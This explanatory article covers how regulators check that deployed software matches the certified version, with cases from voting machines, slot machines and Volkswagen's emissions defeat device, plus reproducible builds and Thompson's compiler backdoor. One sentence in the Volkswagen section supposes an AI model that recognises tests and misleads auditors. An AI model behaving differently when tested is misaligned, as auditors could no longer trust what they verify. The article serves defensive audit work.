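# Verifying that deployed software matches the version regulators certified

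## How software is certified and how a different version can end up in use

Regulators in several industries approve a program before the public may use it. A laboratory examines one version of the software in a slot machine, a voting machine or a car. The regulator approves that version, and the manufacturer then installs copies of it, often thousands, and services them for years. The approval covers only the certified version, which is the exact software the laboratory examined together with any settings the approval names. Someone has to inspect a particular machine to find out whether it runs that version. The same problem now arises for AI models, because the version the public uses may differ from the one an auditor examined.

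In 2003, California officials were still reviewing an upgrade to the AccuVote, a touchscreen voting machine made by Diebold Election Systems, when company employees told them the new software was already in two counties, Alameda and Plumas, Hoffman and Reiterman (2003) reported in *Secretary of State Orders Audit of All Counties' Voting Systems*. At least one county had used unapproved software in that October's recall election. Secretary of State Kevin Shelley, the state's chief elections official, ordered an audit of the voting systems in all 58 counties and made Diebold pay for independent auditors to examine the hardware and software of its other California customers.

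The auditors reported in December, and someone who attended the meeting posted the version numbers to the Interesting People mailing list. The latest certified version of GEMS, the Diebold program that a county's central office uses to run an election, was 117.17. Counties were using 117.20, 117.22, 117.23, 118.18 and 118.18.02. Every Diebold customer in the state had some software or firmware (software stored in the machine itself) that California had not certified, and Los Angeles, Trinity and Lassen counties had versions that also lacked federal approval.

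State staff reported their findings to Shelley and the panel that advised him on voting systems on 20 April 2004. VotersUnite, an election-monitoring site, reprinted the findings in *Voting Machine Mess-up Du Jour* (2004). The staff counted 17 counties in which Diebold had installed uncertified software. *Voting's Hash Problem*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, gives four, but the staff's figure is better; four is the number of counties in which Shelley later banned a Diebold model. The staff also concluded that Diebold had misrepresented the progress of federal testing to get state approval for its newest model, the TSx. Less than a month before the March 2004 primary, the state learned that Diebold had told the federal test laboratory to examine a newer version of the software than the one on the machines California's counties were about to use. Diebold then obtained a one-time approval for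 the installed version with certain patches, rushed to apply them, and missed at least 34 machines, which led to partial recounts.

On 30 April Shelley banned the TSx from the November election in San Diego, San Joaquin, Solano and Kern counties. He also withdrew approval from touchscreens in ten other counties, regardless of manufacturer, until each county added a paper trail or met 23 security conditions, according to the press release in beSpacific's *CA Sec. of State Bans E-Voting in 4 Counties*. One condition was giving the state the source code to evaluate. The Los Angeles Times' *State Blocks Digital Voting* reported that Diebold had apologised the week before for the unapproved software in Alameda but disputed that it had lied. The remaining counties had all met the conditions by 24 August, according to the California Secretary of State's *2004 news releases and advisories* (2004).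 Folmar's *State attorney general joins lawsuit on voting machines* (2004) reported that in September the attorney general closed a criminal investigation without charges and joined whistle-blowers' false-claims suit. Diebold agreed in November to settle for $2.6 million, according to Nextgov's *Calif. settles with Diebold* (2004).

The staff objected that Diebold had installed the software without the examination the law required. None of their seven findings was that the software had altered a vote.

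### From source code to reference hash

The program in a touchscreen voting machine, for example, is written as source code, which is text that people can read. The vendor submits the source code and a sample machine to a test laboratory, where reviewers read the code and try out the machine. Programmers keep working during the review, so a vendor can easily send an older revision than the one it means to sell, or leave out a file. A dishonest vendor can submit a clean copy and sell a different one.

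A vendor can also keep part of a system out of review by describing it as a product that is exempt from testing. US voting standards at the time exempted unmodified commercial off-the-shelf software. Diebold relied on this exemption for its voter-card encoders, which poll workers use to prepare the card that calls up a voter's ballot. Ian Hoffman of the Alameda Newspaper Group obtained memos and drafts from the company's lawyers, and the blog kimalex (2004) excerpted his articles. In drafts of a letter to the state dated 13 February 2004, the lawyers maintained that the encoders were ordinary commercial products that Diebold never modified. The hardware was unmodified, but on the day the letter arrived, technicians in a West Sacramento warehouse were loading Diebold's own software into the encoders. The company's engineers kept rewriting that software until two weeks before the primary. On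 election morning, more than 600 encoders froze or showed error messages, about 24 percent of those in Alameda County and 40 percent of those in San Diego County.

After reviewers read the source code, a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the string of numbers that the processor executes. If the vendor compiles the code alone, the laboratory has only the vendor's word that the binary came from the reviewed source. An engineer may compile from the wrong folder by mistake, or may fraudulently add a few lines before compiling and delete them afterward. Regulators can require a trusted build, which the laboratory performs or witnesses, or a reproducible build, which lets anyone obtain the same binary from the same source.

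The laboratory now needs some way to recognise the approved binary when it meets it again. Inspectors could carry a full copy and compare every byte, but the copy is bulky and usually a trade secret. They carry a hash instead: a short value of fixed length, computed from the file, which changes if the file changes at all. SHA-256 is a widely used method of computing one. Its output is always 256 bits long, written as 64 characters, whether the input is one word or an entire operating system. Here it is for a five-letter word, before and after a change of one character:

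```
hello   2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
Hello   185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

The two values match in three of their 64 positions, and about four matches would be expected by chance. So an inspector who sees a mismatch knows that the file differs, but not whether the difference is one character or the whole program.

The hash of the certified version is called the reference hash, or sometimes a trusted or golden hash. Zetter explains that for American voting machines, the federal Election Assistance Commission and the test laboratories create this hash once the software has passed. Local officials later compute the hash of the software they have and compare it with the reference hash. The method is public and needs no secret, so anyone with the file and the reference hash can repeat the comparison.

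Some different files must have the same hash, because the number of possible files is unlimited but there are only 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes. Such a pair is called a collision. The method is secure only if nobody can find one, and how hard that is depends on how much freedom the searcher has. A second preimage is a different file with the same hash as a given file, such as the certified program. With SHA-256, finding one by trial and error would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. Someone who can choose both files would need only about 2<sup>128</sup>. Similarly, among 23 people there is an even chance that two share a birthday, but it takes 253 people to give an even chance that one of them shares yours. Even 2<sup>128</sup> attempts would take a billion computers, each trying a billion files a second, about ten trillion years.

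An outsider who wants to replace an approved program needs a second preimage, but the vendor needs only a collision because it writes the program itself. It could prepare two files with the same hash, submit the harmless one, install the other, and pass every hash check afterwards. Researchers have been able to produce collisions for MD5, an older hash method, since 2004. A matching MD5 hash is therefore still good evidence that the file wasn't changed by accident, but rather poor evidence that the vendor didn't swap it deliberately.

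The reference hash can be wrong. A clerk may record the value for the wrong file, or the list may leave out files that affect how the machine runs. Anyone who can edit the published list can make any program pass. For this reason, the Election Assistance Commission's *What is hash validation and why should election officials care?* advises officials to get the reference value from a source they trust and to compute their own hash with an independent tool. It also warns that a match is not evidence that the source is legitimate.

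A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key, a long secret number, approved a particular file and that nobody has changed the file since. The signer computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a value that only the key's holder could have made. Anyone can check this value with the matching public key. An inspector cannot tell from a valid signature alone whether the file is the one the laboratory examined, because a vendor can sign an uncertified program as easily as a certified one.

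### From delivery to update

Even with a correct reference hash on record, the wrong program can end up on the machines. A supplier may ship the wrong disc, or someone with access to the shipment may swap it. In 2007 California accused another vendor, Election Systems & Software (ES&S), of selling machines the state had not certified. The state had certified version 1.0 of the company's AutoMARK ballot-marking machine in 2005. According to The Register (2007), ES&S then sold at least 972 machines of a substantially different version 1.1, which it had never submitted for certification but which carried the official approval sticker. Five counties, including San Francisco, bought them. ABC News' *California Challenges E-Voting Systems* reported that the law allowed a fine of up to $10,000 per machine. Secretary of State Debra Bowen said she would seek the maximum of $9.7 million, plus the $5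 million cost of the machines, if a hearing found a violation. The sticker would have given county officials little reason to doubt the machines, but it did not prove that their version was certified.

In the 17 Diebold counties, the problem arose at installation. The range of GEMS versions looks more like piecemeal upgrading than a plot to change results. But Hoffman reported, according to a summary by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, that Diebold knowingly used uncertified software after its own lawyers had warned that this was illegal. The 34 unpatched machines were simply a mistake, in which the old version stayed on when a new one should have replaced it. Zetter reports that ES&S told Texas in 2020 that its own technicians perform all software upgrades there. A county that also relies on those technicians to confirm the version has no independent check on their work.

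Once a voting machine is in operation, its program may stay the same, but election staff load a new ballot for each election and choose the settings. A 2005 report on electronic voting by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, collected examples of ballot problems. One California county showed some voters the wrong electronic ballot in the March 2004 primary, so they could not vote in certain races. A Pennsylvania county misprogrammed its ballot, and in some precincts the share of ballots with no recorded vote reached 80 percent. In both cases, a hash of the voting program alone would still have matched the certified version. Someone with a few minutes' access to a machine can also replace the program between inspections. Some devices send a signed statement of what they are running, called an attestation, but altered software may be able to produce the expected answer.

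After certification, the program changes when the vendor finds a bug or a county asks for a feature. In principle, every update must go back to the laboratory and repeat all the same steps. That takes months, during which the vendor may not install the repair for a fault it knows its customers have. Much of the pressure to use uncertified software comes from this delay, and some of it is pressure to do something useful. California let counties use entire experimental voting systems without state approval, and memos that Hoffman obtained show Diebold's lawyers, who were looking for a way around the process, considering whether to call a new piece of uncertified software "experimental".

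Besides the California case, GAO noted one in Indiana, where officials had caught a different vendor installing uncertified software. It reported that security experts and election officials were concerned that vendors or local staff might do the same elsewhere, knowingly or not. It also reported that election officials had replied that nobody had ever proved a fraud committed by tampering with an electronic voting system. The concern could still be valid, because a substitution is unlikely to be found unless someone compares the installed software with the certified version.

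### Identity, authorisation and behaviour

An inspector checking a voting machine may want to know whether its software is the certified version (identity), whether someone entitled to release it did so (authorisation), or whether it behaves as it did in testing (behaviour). Comparing hashes helps establish identity, and checking a signature helps establish authorisation. Behaviour is the hardest to establish and requires testing the software or reading its code.

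Software can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose Diebold had signed everything it installed in California. Every signature in all 17 counties would have been valid, because the software did come from Diebold, but every comparison with the state's reference hash would have failed. Diebold was entitled to write the software but not to decide that it would be used in California's elections. A signature is useful to a regulator only if the signing key belongs to whoever the law puts in charge of release and has not been stolen. A hash can also match when the installation is unauthorised, for example if a county employee copies the certified program from an old disc onto a machine without permission.

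Certification does not determine how software behaves. The uncertified versions of GEMS may have counted every vote correctly, and certified software can be flawed. A security team working for Maryland found that Diebold had written passwords and encryption keys directly into its touchscreen software. One of its members, Michael Wertheimer, said that anyone with the password could erase the votes on a machine or add 50,000. GAO observed that most of the systems in which reviewers had found weak security had already passed laboratory testing and been certified. Experts GAO consulted pointed out that functional tests exercise a machine under normal conditions, so code triggered only by an unusual command or a particular date can go undetected. Source code review might have caught such code, but reviewers at the time concentrated on coding conventions, comments and line length. If the laboratory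 misses a hidden function, the reference hash is computed from a program that contains it, and every exact copy in the field will match that hash.

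## What it means for two versions to be the same

A voting machine stores the program that records votes, an operating system, pictures, logs, the ballot for the next election and sometimes votes. No two machines in use will match in all of this, so an inspector needs a list of the files and settings that should match. Two versions are the same if every item on that list has its approved value. The approved value is normally the reference hash for a file, and whatever the regulator allowed for a setting.

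A match is evidence only about the files on the list. If the list names only the voting program, a match is no evidence about the operating system, which could in principle change what appears on the screen. If the inspector hashes every approved file but never looks for others, someone could add a second program and every hash would still match. The American federal guidelines for voting systems address added files separately. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Test Assertions for VVSG 1.0 Section 7.4.6* (2015), officials must verify that a machine contains no unauthorised software, and the vendor must give them a way to list every software file on it.

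### Files and settings outside the hash

The laboratory has to leave some items off its list because they must change. Officials often write the election definition, a data file containing a ballot's contests, candidates and layout, years after the laboratory has finished with the program, so the laboratory has nothing to hash. Vote records change with every ballot. NIST's *Setup Validation* (2006), a discussion draft, distinguishes static software, which isn't expected to change, from dynamic software, which changes at times or in ways that are usually unpredictable. According to the draft, inspecting dynamic software would reveal little because an inspector can't practically reconstruct the events that changed it.

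A county can record its own hash of an election definition and compare it with the copy on each machine. A match doesn't show that the ballot was programmed correctly, so staff also run test ballots with known votes through the machine. Vote counters should read zero before the polls open. The NIST staff suggested that after voting ends, officials can compare the totals with the number of people who voted. If every voter must choose for, against or abstain, the three totals should add up to the number of voters. This comparison catches only missing or extra votes, because the sum would be the same if the machine had moved votes from one answer to another.

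On a slot machine, a setting outside the hash can matter more to the player than anything in the program. One such setting is the payback percentage, the share of all money wagered that the machine returns to players in the long run. A regulator can approve one game with several percentages and let the casino choose among them. The casino keeps $5 of every $100 wagered at 95 percent and $12 at 88 percent, but the program file and its hash are the same at both settings.

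The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) treat the payback percentage as part of a game's configuration, like the coin value and the maximum bet. They let an inspector hash the control programs, the data and graphics, or both. Even hashing both may not reveal the percentage in use, because the data can include every permitted paytable (the table of winning combinations and prizes) while a separate setting selects one. For games run from a central server, Nevada also requires the system to be able to list every paytable change, with the date, the time and the ID of the person who made it. To verify the odds, an inspector needs the hash and either that record or the setting itself.

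### The ExpressVote dispute

In August 2020, Texas was examining a new version of the software for the ExpressVote 1.0, an ES&S touchscreen machine that prints voters' marked ballots. The examiners asked to run the hash check themselves, according to the news site WhoWhatWhy's *Election Assistance Commission Investigated ES&S Voting Systems*. One file, sysload.bmp, did not match. It is a bitmap image that shows a copyright notice for a few seconds while the machine starts.

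ES&S had two ways of installing software. A technician could open the machine, remove a memory card and write a complete new copy of everything to it. This takes a screwdriver and some care, because the card sits on nine pins that can bend, according to the test laboratory Pro V&V's *Engineer Change Order (ECO) Analysis Form*. The technician could instead plug in a USB stick, which was much faster but replaced only the voting program and the software on two circuit boards, leaving the old picture in place. A machine updated this way from version 5.2.2.0 to 6.0.2.0 would still show the years 2011–2016, while the certified picture for the new version showed 2011–2018.

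Charles Pinney, a lawyer for the Texas Secretary of State, sent the examiners' questions to ES&S (correspondence in Pinney, *Additional Examiner Questions*, 2020). Susan Parmer replied for the company on 2 September that the result was "still considered a match" if sysload.bmp was the only file that differed. She argued that an attack through the USB update was of little concern because the update did not touch this picture file and only the start-up software read it. She added that any other change to the picture would also cause a mismatch and so alert officials to an attack. Two weeks later she told the state that the check had not failed, because it had given the result ES&S expected.

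Her last argument was the weakest. Brian Mechler, one of the examiners, pointed out that if officials had learned to ignore a mismatch on this file, a malicious change to it would not alert anyone. He also cited National Security Agency guidance that attackers can use bitmap files to exploit the software that opens them. An insider would now know which file nobody was inspecting. Christina Adkins, the legal director of the state's elections division, told ES&S that a county had only the company's word that the mismatch was the expected one. In an email that Zetter quotes, she wrote that the check identifies a mismatch but does not distinguish an expected one from a malicious one. The NIST staff had made much the same point in 2006, when they wrote that verification can detect a modification but not whether it was accidental or deliberate.

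Adkins was right about the check as ES&S was interpreting it, but officials could have distinguished a harmless mismatch from a dangerous one by also comparing the unexpected file's hash with the reference hashes for older versions, if they had them. An old copyright picture would match the hash recorded when the laboratory examined that version, while a file that someone had tampered with would match none of the recorded hashes.

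ES&S's account gave Texas some reason for distrust. The company first said that no machine in use had the mismatch, then acknowledged that some did. It told the federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) that it learned of the problem on 4 September, but Parmer had written in an email two days earlier that the mismatch had already been noticed in testing. She also wrote that ES&S staff had discussed it with Texas counties. Mechler had also found that the company's checking script could report a match without comparing anything.

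### How the regulators settled it

Texas required an exact match. On 24 September, the state told ES&S that it had no indication of security or performance problems, but that the USB method was uncertified and the company had to reinstall the software in 18 counties. ES&S sent 21 employees, who finished the work on 1 October.

At first the federal Election Assistance Commission was almost as strict. In a letter of 29 September, included in its *ExpressVote 1.0 Trusted Build* (2020), it warned ES&S that it might withdraw certification. ES&S had claimed that the test laboratories had reviewed the USB method, and both laboratories denied it. But the presidential election was then 35 days away, and many machines outside Texas were involved. By 1 October the commission had listed about 12,000 machines in 16 other states and the District of Columbia as affected or possibly affected, in addition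 to the 720 in Texas. That day it proposed treating the old pictures as a minor change.

Pro V&V had by then compared the USB copy with the trusted build and updated a machine by each method. It found that the picture was the only difference and that the mismatch did not affect how the machine worked. The commission wrote that Texas hired the laboratory, but emails released with its letters show that ES&S did. The finding is good evidence that the USB method was harmless on a clean machine, but it is not evidence about the picture file on any particular machine in a county warehouse, which was Texas's concern.

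On 6 October ES&S asked the commission to accept every certified copyright picture on every certified version of the machine. It said there were seven pictures. It also listed other files that change in normal use and might show up as mismatches. Pro V&V endorsed the request on 12 October, with a table of acceptable hashes. The table has only six different hashes; the seventh belongs to an old Florida version that the request did not cover. The commission approved the change that month.

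The second laboratory, SLI Compliance, added the comparison that had been missing. If the picture did not match, the county had to look up its hash in the list of certified pictures, and if it wasn't there, reinstall everything. The three rules give different results:

| Picture on the machine | Texas's rule | ES&S's original rule | SLI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified for this version | Pass | Pass | Pass |
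| Certified for another version | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Altered by an attacker | Fail | Pass | Fail |

SLI's rule is the best of the three for this file. Counties don't have to reinstall software just because a copyright date differs, and an attacker could defeat the check only with a different file that has the same hash as one of the certified pictures. It would be a bad rule for the voting program, because someone could reinstall an old certified version with a known fault. The rule also works only if counties carry it out. WhoWhatWhy found no sign in the documents that the commission had told state officials they must follow the instruction, which was at the end of the laboratory's reports.

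The Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a training course for county officials, still teaches the strict rule that a check succeeds only if the two hashes are identical. If a check fails, officials first make sure that they used the right reference hash and followed the right steps, then ask the vendor or the state for help.

### Engineering change orders

The Election Assistance Commission settled the dispute with an engineering change order, its procedure for admitting a small change without full recertification. The commission's *Engineering Change Orders* (2024) defines this as a change to a certified system that is "minor in nature and effect". The vendor proposes the change, a test laboratory reviews and endorses it, and the commission approves it. Anything larger counts as a modification and must be tested. The commission's manual also rules out this procedure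 for any change with a "reasonable and identifiable potential" to affect the system's performance and its compliance with the voting standard.

Many of these changes are routine. The Election Assistance Commission's *ECO 1160* (2023) covers new USB drive models for an ES&S system, needed because the manufacturer had stopped making the old ones. Without a procedure for such changes, a county might have to choose between running out of drives and using an uncertified system.

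Some engineering change orders change the program itself. The Election Assistance Commission's *ES&S ECO 1111 Analysis Form* describes a patch to the software that prepares touchscreen ballots. The new code processes 100 items at once instead of one, which cuts the time for that step by more than 75 percent. The laboratory read the source code, built and installed the patch, and tested it before recommending approval. Inspectors then need a new reference hash, or every correctly updated system will fail the comparison.

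A certified version can cover several slightly different systems. In September 2025, the Election Assistance Commission reviewed the equipment of Cochise County, Arizona, to verify that the system was "identical" to the one it had certified. But the commission's *Hash Verification Project Report* (2026) counted any change made under an approved order as part of the certified configuration. This use of "identical" is sensible as long as the list of approved changes is complete and inspectors have it. However, a successful check then depends partly on someone's earlier judgement that a change was minor, and a hash cannot confirm that judgement.

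### Identical software that behaves differently

Requiring the deployed software to be identical to the certified version would not have helped with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, it needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which relies on the carmaker's application and on tests of a representative car. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust.

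On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen covering diesel cars with 2.0-litre engines from model years 2009 to 2015. The agency estimated that about 482,000 had been sold in the United States. The engine-control software used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. During a test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it switched to other settings, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on how people drove them. Under US law, such a mechanism is a defeat device. In January 2016 the Justice Department sued over nearly 600,000 vehicles, including some with larger engines.

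The test car and the customers' cars had the same software, including the defeat device, so a reference hash from the test car would have matched the customers' cars. Hashing more files would not have exposed the defeat device either, because it relied on steering angle and speed, which are inputs that change from second to second.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. After they published their results in 2014, Volkswagen recalled the cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem. California's air regulator tested updated cars and found that they still exceeded the limits on the road. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the discrepancy.

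The EPA found that Volkswagen's cars did not match the company's written applications for certification. Carmakers must disclose in these applications any software that reduces the effect of the emission controls, and Volkswagen had not done so. The agency therefore held that the certificates did not cover the cars. A regulator can make this comparison only after it has learned what the software does. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any vehicle under driving conditions outside the standard pattern, so that software could not so easily recognise a test. An AI model that recognises tests could mislead an auditor as Volkswagen's software misled the EPA.

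## From reviewed source code to the installed program

Regulators might have found Volkswagen's defeat device by reading the source code of its engine-control software. But a car runs a binary, and a source code review is evidence about the car only if the binary was compiled from that source. A field check, an inspection of software on equipment already in use, can't show that it was. The laboratory computes the reference hash from the approved binary, so a matching hash shows that a machine has that binary, but not which source code it was compiled from.

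*Attestable builds* (2025), a paper on proving where a binary came from, points out that audit reports generally cite a version in the source code repository rather than the hash of the program the company ships. Experts can take a binary apart to study it, but this is slow and they can easily miss something. Regulators instead try to secure the step from source to binary with either a trusted build or a reproducible build.

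### Trusted builds of voting machines

In the United States, the laboratory that tests a voting system also compiles it. The EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0* requires the laboratory to finish its source code review first and record a hash of every source file. The laboratory then takes these steps:

1. It completely erases a computer, installs the compiler and other tools, records a hash of the result and copies the disk.
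2. It checks the hashes of the source code and the tools to make sure that neither has changed, then loads the source code and compiles it.
3. It records the hashes of the new binaries, copies the disk again and makes the installation discs.
4. It installs the binaries on the machine it is testing and records a hash of every voting system file there.

The laboratory controls the computer during the trusted build, though the manufacturer may watch. The commission receives a copy of the build, and the manual allows no other "final" build afterwards. According to the EAC's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?*, the laboratory must also get operating systems and other commercial products from trusted third parties and check their hashes. A check like this could have shown that Diebold's voter-card encoders were not the unmodified commercial products the company claimed they were.

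Pro V&V's *Attachment C Trusted Build* (2025) records a build of software for Smartmatic voting machines at the laboratory in Huntsville, Alabama, on 25 July 2025, with a witness from Smartmatic. It lists the laptop, its operating system, the two encrypted source archives used and the 13 files produced, with a hash for each file. In a companion record for Smartmatic's server and workstation software, one hash has 65 characters instead of 64 and begins with "v", a letter that never appears in a hexadecimal SHA-256 value. The file is only a public key, and the "v" is probably a typo, but anyone who pasted that value into a checking program would get a mismatch.

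A county that relies on a trusted build has to trust the compiler, and it has to trust the laboratory's staff to compile the source they reviewed and record the results honestly. The manual gives only the manufacturer a right to observe, and the manufacturer may be paying the laboratory, as ES&S did in the ExpressVote dispute. The copied disks offer some protection, because an investigator could use them to repeat the compilation years later. They also make it easier to update a certified program, because the laboratory can take the old build environment out of storage, verify its hash and compile the manufacturer's changed files there.

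### Comparing two compilations of a slot machine program

Gaming laboratories also compile the source, but they use the result to check a program the manufacturer has already compiled. Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) tests gambling equipment for regulators. Under the submission rules in GLI (2016), a manufacturer submits the finished program, the complete source code, and the compiler and other tools. If the tools don't run on an ordinary PC, the manufacturer supplies the computer too. The laboratory compiles the source, and the result must be identical to the submitted program. A manufacturer that wants the laboratory to witness a compilation instead must arrange this in advance.

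If the manufacturer compiled anything other than the submitted source, by mistake or on purpose, the two binaries will differ. A rigged compiler is harder to catch because the laboratory gets its copy of the compiler from the manufacturer, so both binaries would contain the same hidden code and match. For random number generators, the 2016 rules also let the laboratory identify the tested files by an MD5 hash, which a dishonest manufacturer could defeat by preparing two different files with the same hash.

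GLI's rules state that date and time stamps can make the two binaries differ even when the source is the same. The manufacturer has to give the laboratory a way to compensate for the stamps.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

Programmers who want reproducible builds try to remove such differences altogether. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the program. Holger Levsen works on reproducibility for Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of separately compiled packages.

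Levsen puts timestamps first among the reasons that builds of the same source differ. Many tools write the current time into the files they produce, so a program compiled at 10:00 differs from the same program compiled at 10:01. Programmers can remove the date or set the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH variable, which makes tools that support it use a fixed date, usually that of the last change to the source.

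A compiler may also record the build path, which is the folder it worked in, so builds of the same source code in /home/anna/game and /home/ben/game differ. Builders can prevent this by agreeing on one folder or by telling the compiler to write a fixed name instead.

Two computers can list the files in the same folder in different orders, so a script that packs files in the order it receives them can produce different packages. Sorting the files by name first prevents this. The Reproducible Builds (2026) project maintains disorderfs, a file system that deliberately varies the order in which it lists files, to find scripts that don't sort them.

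Different versions of a compiler may translate the same line of source into different instructions, so builders record the exact version of the compiler and of every library, then install those versions again for the rebuild. Debian records these versions in a .buildinfo file for each package.

Profile-guided optimisation introduces variation between builds that is harder to remove. Developers first run the program to measure which parts are busiest, and the compiler then uses those measurements to make it faster. The measurements can vary from run to run, so the same source code can compile to different programs.

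Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, searched for these causes in 86,317 packages whose rebuilt files did not match the originals. They found build dates in 14.8 percent, environment variables (such as the number of processor cores) in 2.2 percent, random build IDs in 2.2 percent and details of the build machine's system in 1.3 percent. Together, these causes explained only 19.7 percent of the mismatches. A mismatch is therefore poor evidence of tampering unless the program normally builds reproducibly, and an attacker's change could go unnoticed among thousands of harmless ones.

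### How often rebuilding succeeds

The packages in that study came from Nix, a system that compiles each program in a sealed environment containing only the inputs its recipe names. Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots taken between 2017 and 2023, and more than 99 percent still compiled. The share that came out identical ranged from 69 to 91 percent and generally rose, apart from a sharp drop in June 2020, after an update to pip, the standard installer for Python packages, cut the share of identical Python packages to 6 percent. The same researchers later found that up to 93 percent were identical for 2024, as Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in June.

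Debian tests its packages in two ways. One is a stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions. According to Reproducible Builds, 95.4 percent of the packages in "forky", the next Debian release, passed it on the type of processor found in most PCs. The other test repeats the original build as closely as possible and compares the result with the binary Debian distributes. In May 2026, Levsen gave a pass rate of 97.2 percent for the same release and processor. The second test is easier to pass, but it is more relevant to whether an installed program came from its source.

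Debian runs the second test with a program called rebuilderd. It reads the .buildinfo file, reinstalls the listed tools, compiles the package and compares the two binaries bit by bit. A user who relies on one rebuilder has only moved their trust from Debian to that rebuilder, so Levsen asked others to run their own. Five or six were already running for Debian. In June, Reproducible Builds described a demonstration in which a Debian computer installs a package only after enough independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they got the same binary. An attacker would then have to compromise several rebuilders.

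Since 9 May 2026, Debian's software has blocked unreproducible new packages from entering "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. It also blocks updates to packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Paul Gevers announced the change in *bits from the release team* (2026). Packages that were already unreproducible may stay for now, and Gevers said in a follow-up that maintainers could ask for exceptions.

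The list of exceptions that Debian (2026) published in November includes the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In September the release team waived the rule for versions of GCC 15 and GCC 16, the compilers that build much of the rest of Debian. The only explanation on the list is "irc", meaning that the team discussed it in a chat room.

Rates are far lower where nobody enforces such a rule. Dietrich and colleagues rebuilt popular Python packages with two automatic tools, and only 15.4 percent of one tool's results and 19.1 percent of the other's were identical to the published files, according to Reproducible Builds' July report. In February, Reproducible Builds (2026) described Oreofe Solarin's attempt to build Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, from 2,000 public repositories. Only 56 percent of the repositories produced an image, and 2.7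 percent of those were reproducible without changes to the build configuration.

Reproducibility can also be lost over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) covers 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Only 83.7 percent still compiled, and most of the failures happened because a dependency had disappeared. Of those that compiled, 94 percent were still reproducible. For a voting machine that stays in use for ten years, a copy of the whole build environment is well worth keeping, as the EAC's laboratories do.

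### Thompson's compiler attack

Any number of rebuilders can agree on a bad binary if they all use the same bad compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described how this could happen in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson first changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen this. So Thompson made another change: whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it added both changes to the new compiler. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both changes from the source, and the resulting binary would still add them to every compiler it built from the clean source.

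The argument runs as follows:

1. A new compiler normally comes from compiling its source code with an older compiler.
2. A compiler can add code that is not in the source it is compiling.
3. A compiler can recognise its own source code, and add to the new compiler the same code that does the adding.
4. Hidden code can therefore pass from each compiler to the next while all the source code is clean.
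5. So reading source code, even the compiler's, cannot prove that a binary is clean.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His argument against relying on source review is sound, and it also applies to reproducible builds. In a paper that Reproducible Builds summarised in June, Muto and Suzaki warn that rebuilding can reproduce a compromised build undetected.

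It's harder to say how practical the attack is. The rigged compiler has to recognise the login program and its own source code even after other programmers have rewritten parts of them. If it looks for too exact a pattern, the next update will stop the attack. If the pattern is too loose, the compiler will damage other programs and someone may investigate. The attack is much easier for a slot machine manufacturer that supplies the laboratory's compiler, because the manufacturer can rig a new copy for each submission.

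### Wheeler's reply

David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a test for Thompson's attack in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 doctoral dissertation. Wheeler called it diverse double-compiling. It needs the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from an unrelated supplier. In the simplest case, it works like this:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the suspect compiler, and check that the result is identical to the suspect compiler. If it isn't, the test can't be used in this form.
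2. Compile the same source code with the unrelated compiler. This produces an intermediate compiler.
3. Compile the same source code again, this time with the intermediate compiler.
4. Compare the final result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The intermediate compiler will differ from the suspect one because the unrelated compiler generates different instructions. But if the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the suspect and intermediate compilers are both translations of the same source code, so they should produce the same output, and the final result will match the suspect compiler exactly. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's hidden code and the unrelated one does not, the hidden code never gets into the intermediate compiler, and the final result will differ.

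The test works only if the unrelated compiler translates the source correctly and contains no hidden code that affects this particular compilation, though it may have other faults. A compiler built from the suspect compiler's source must always produce the same output from the same input, and the computer and the program that compares the files must be trustworthy. Wheeler tried the test on tcc, a small C compiler, and later on GCC. Ordinary bugs in tcc first caused a mismatch. The test also detected a deliberate attack in a Lisp compiler.

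Wheeler's reply shows that Thompson's conclusion is too pessimistic, though it doesn't refute his premises. Users don't have to write all the code themselves. To pass the test, an attacker has to rig both compilers to recognise the same source code, and the user can repeat the test with a third compiler. A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read that source.

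Programmers are also trying to make the starting point smaller. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, which Reproducible Builds mentioned in February, presents a C compiler that runs in the standard Unix command shell. There are many independent versions of the shell, and an attacker would have to rig whichever one the tester picked. Developers of Guix, a system similar to Nix, start with a 357-byte binary, which an expert can check by hand, and use it to build larger and larger tools until they have a modern compiler (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*).

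### What rebuilding could have caught in the xz attack

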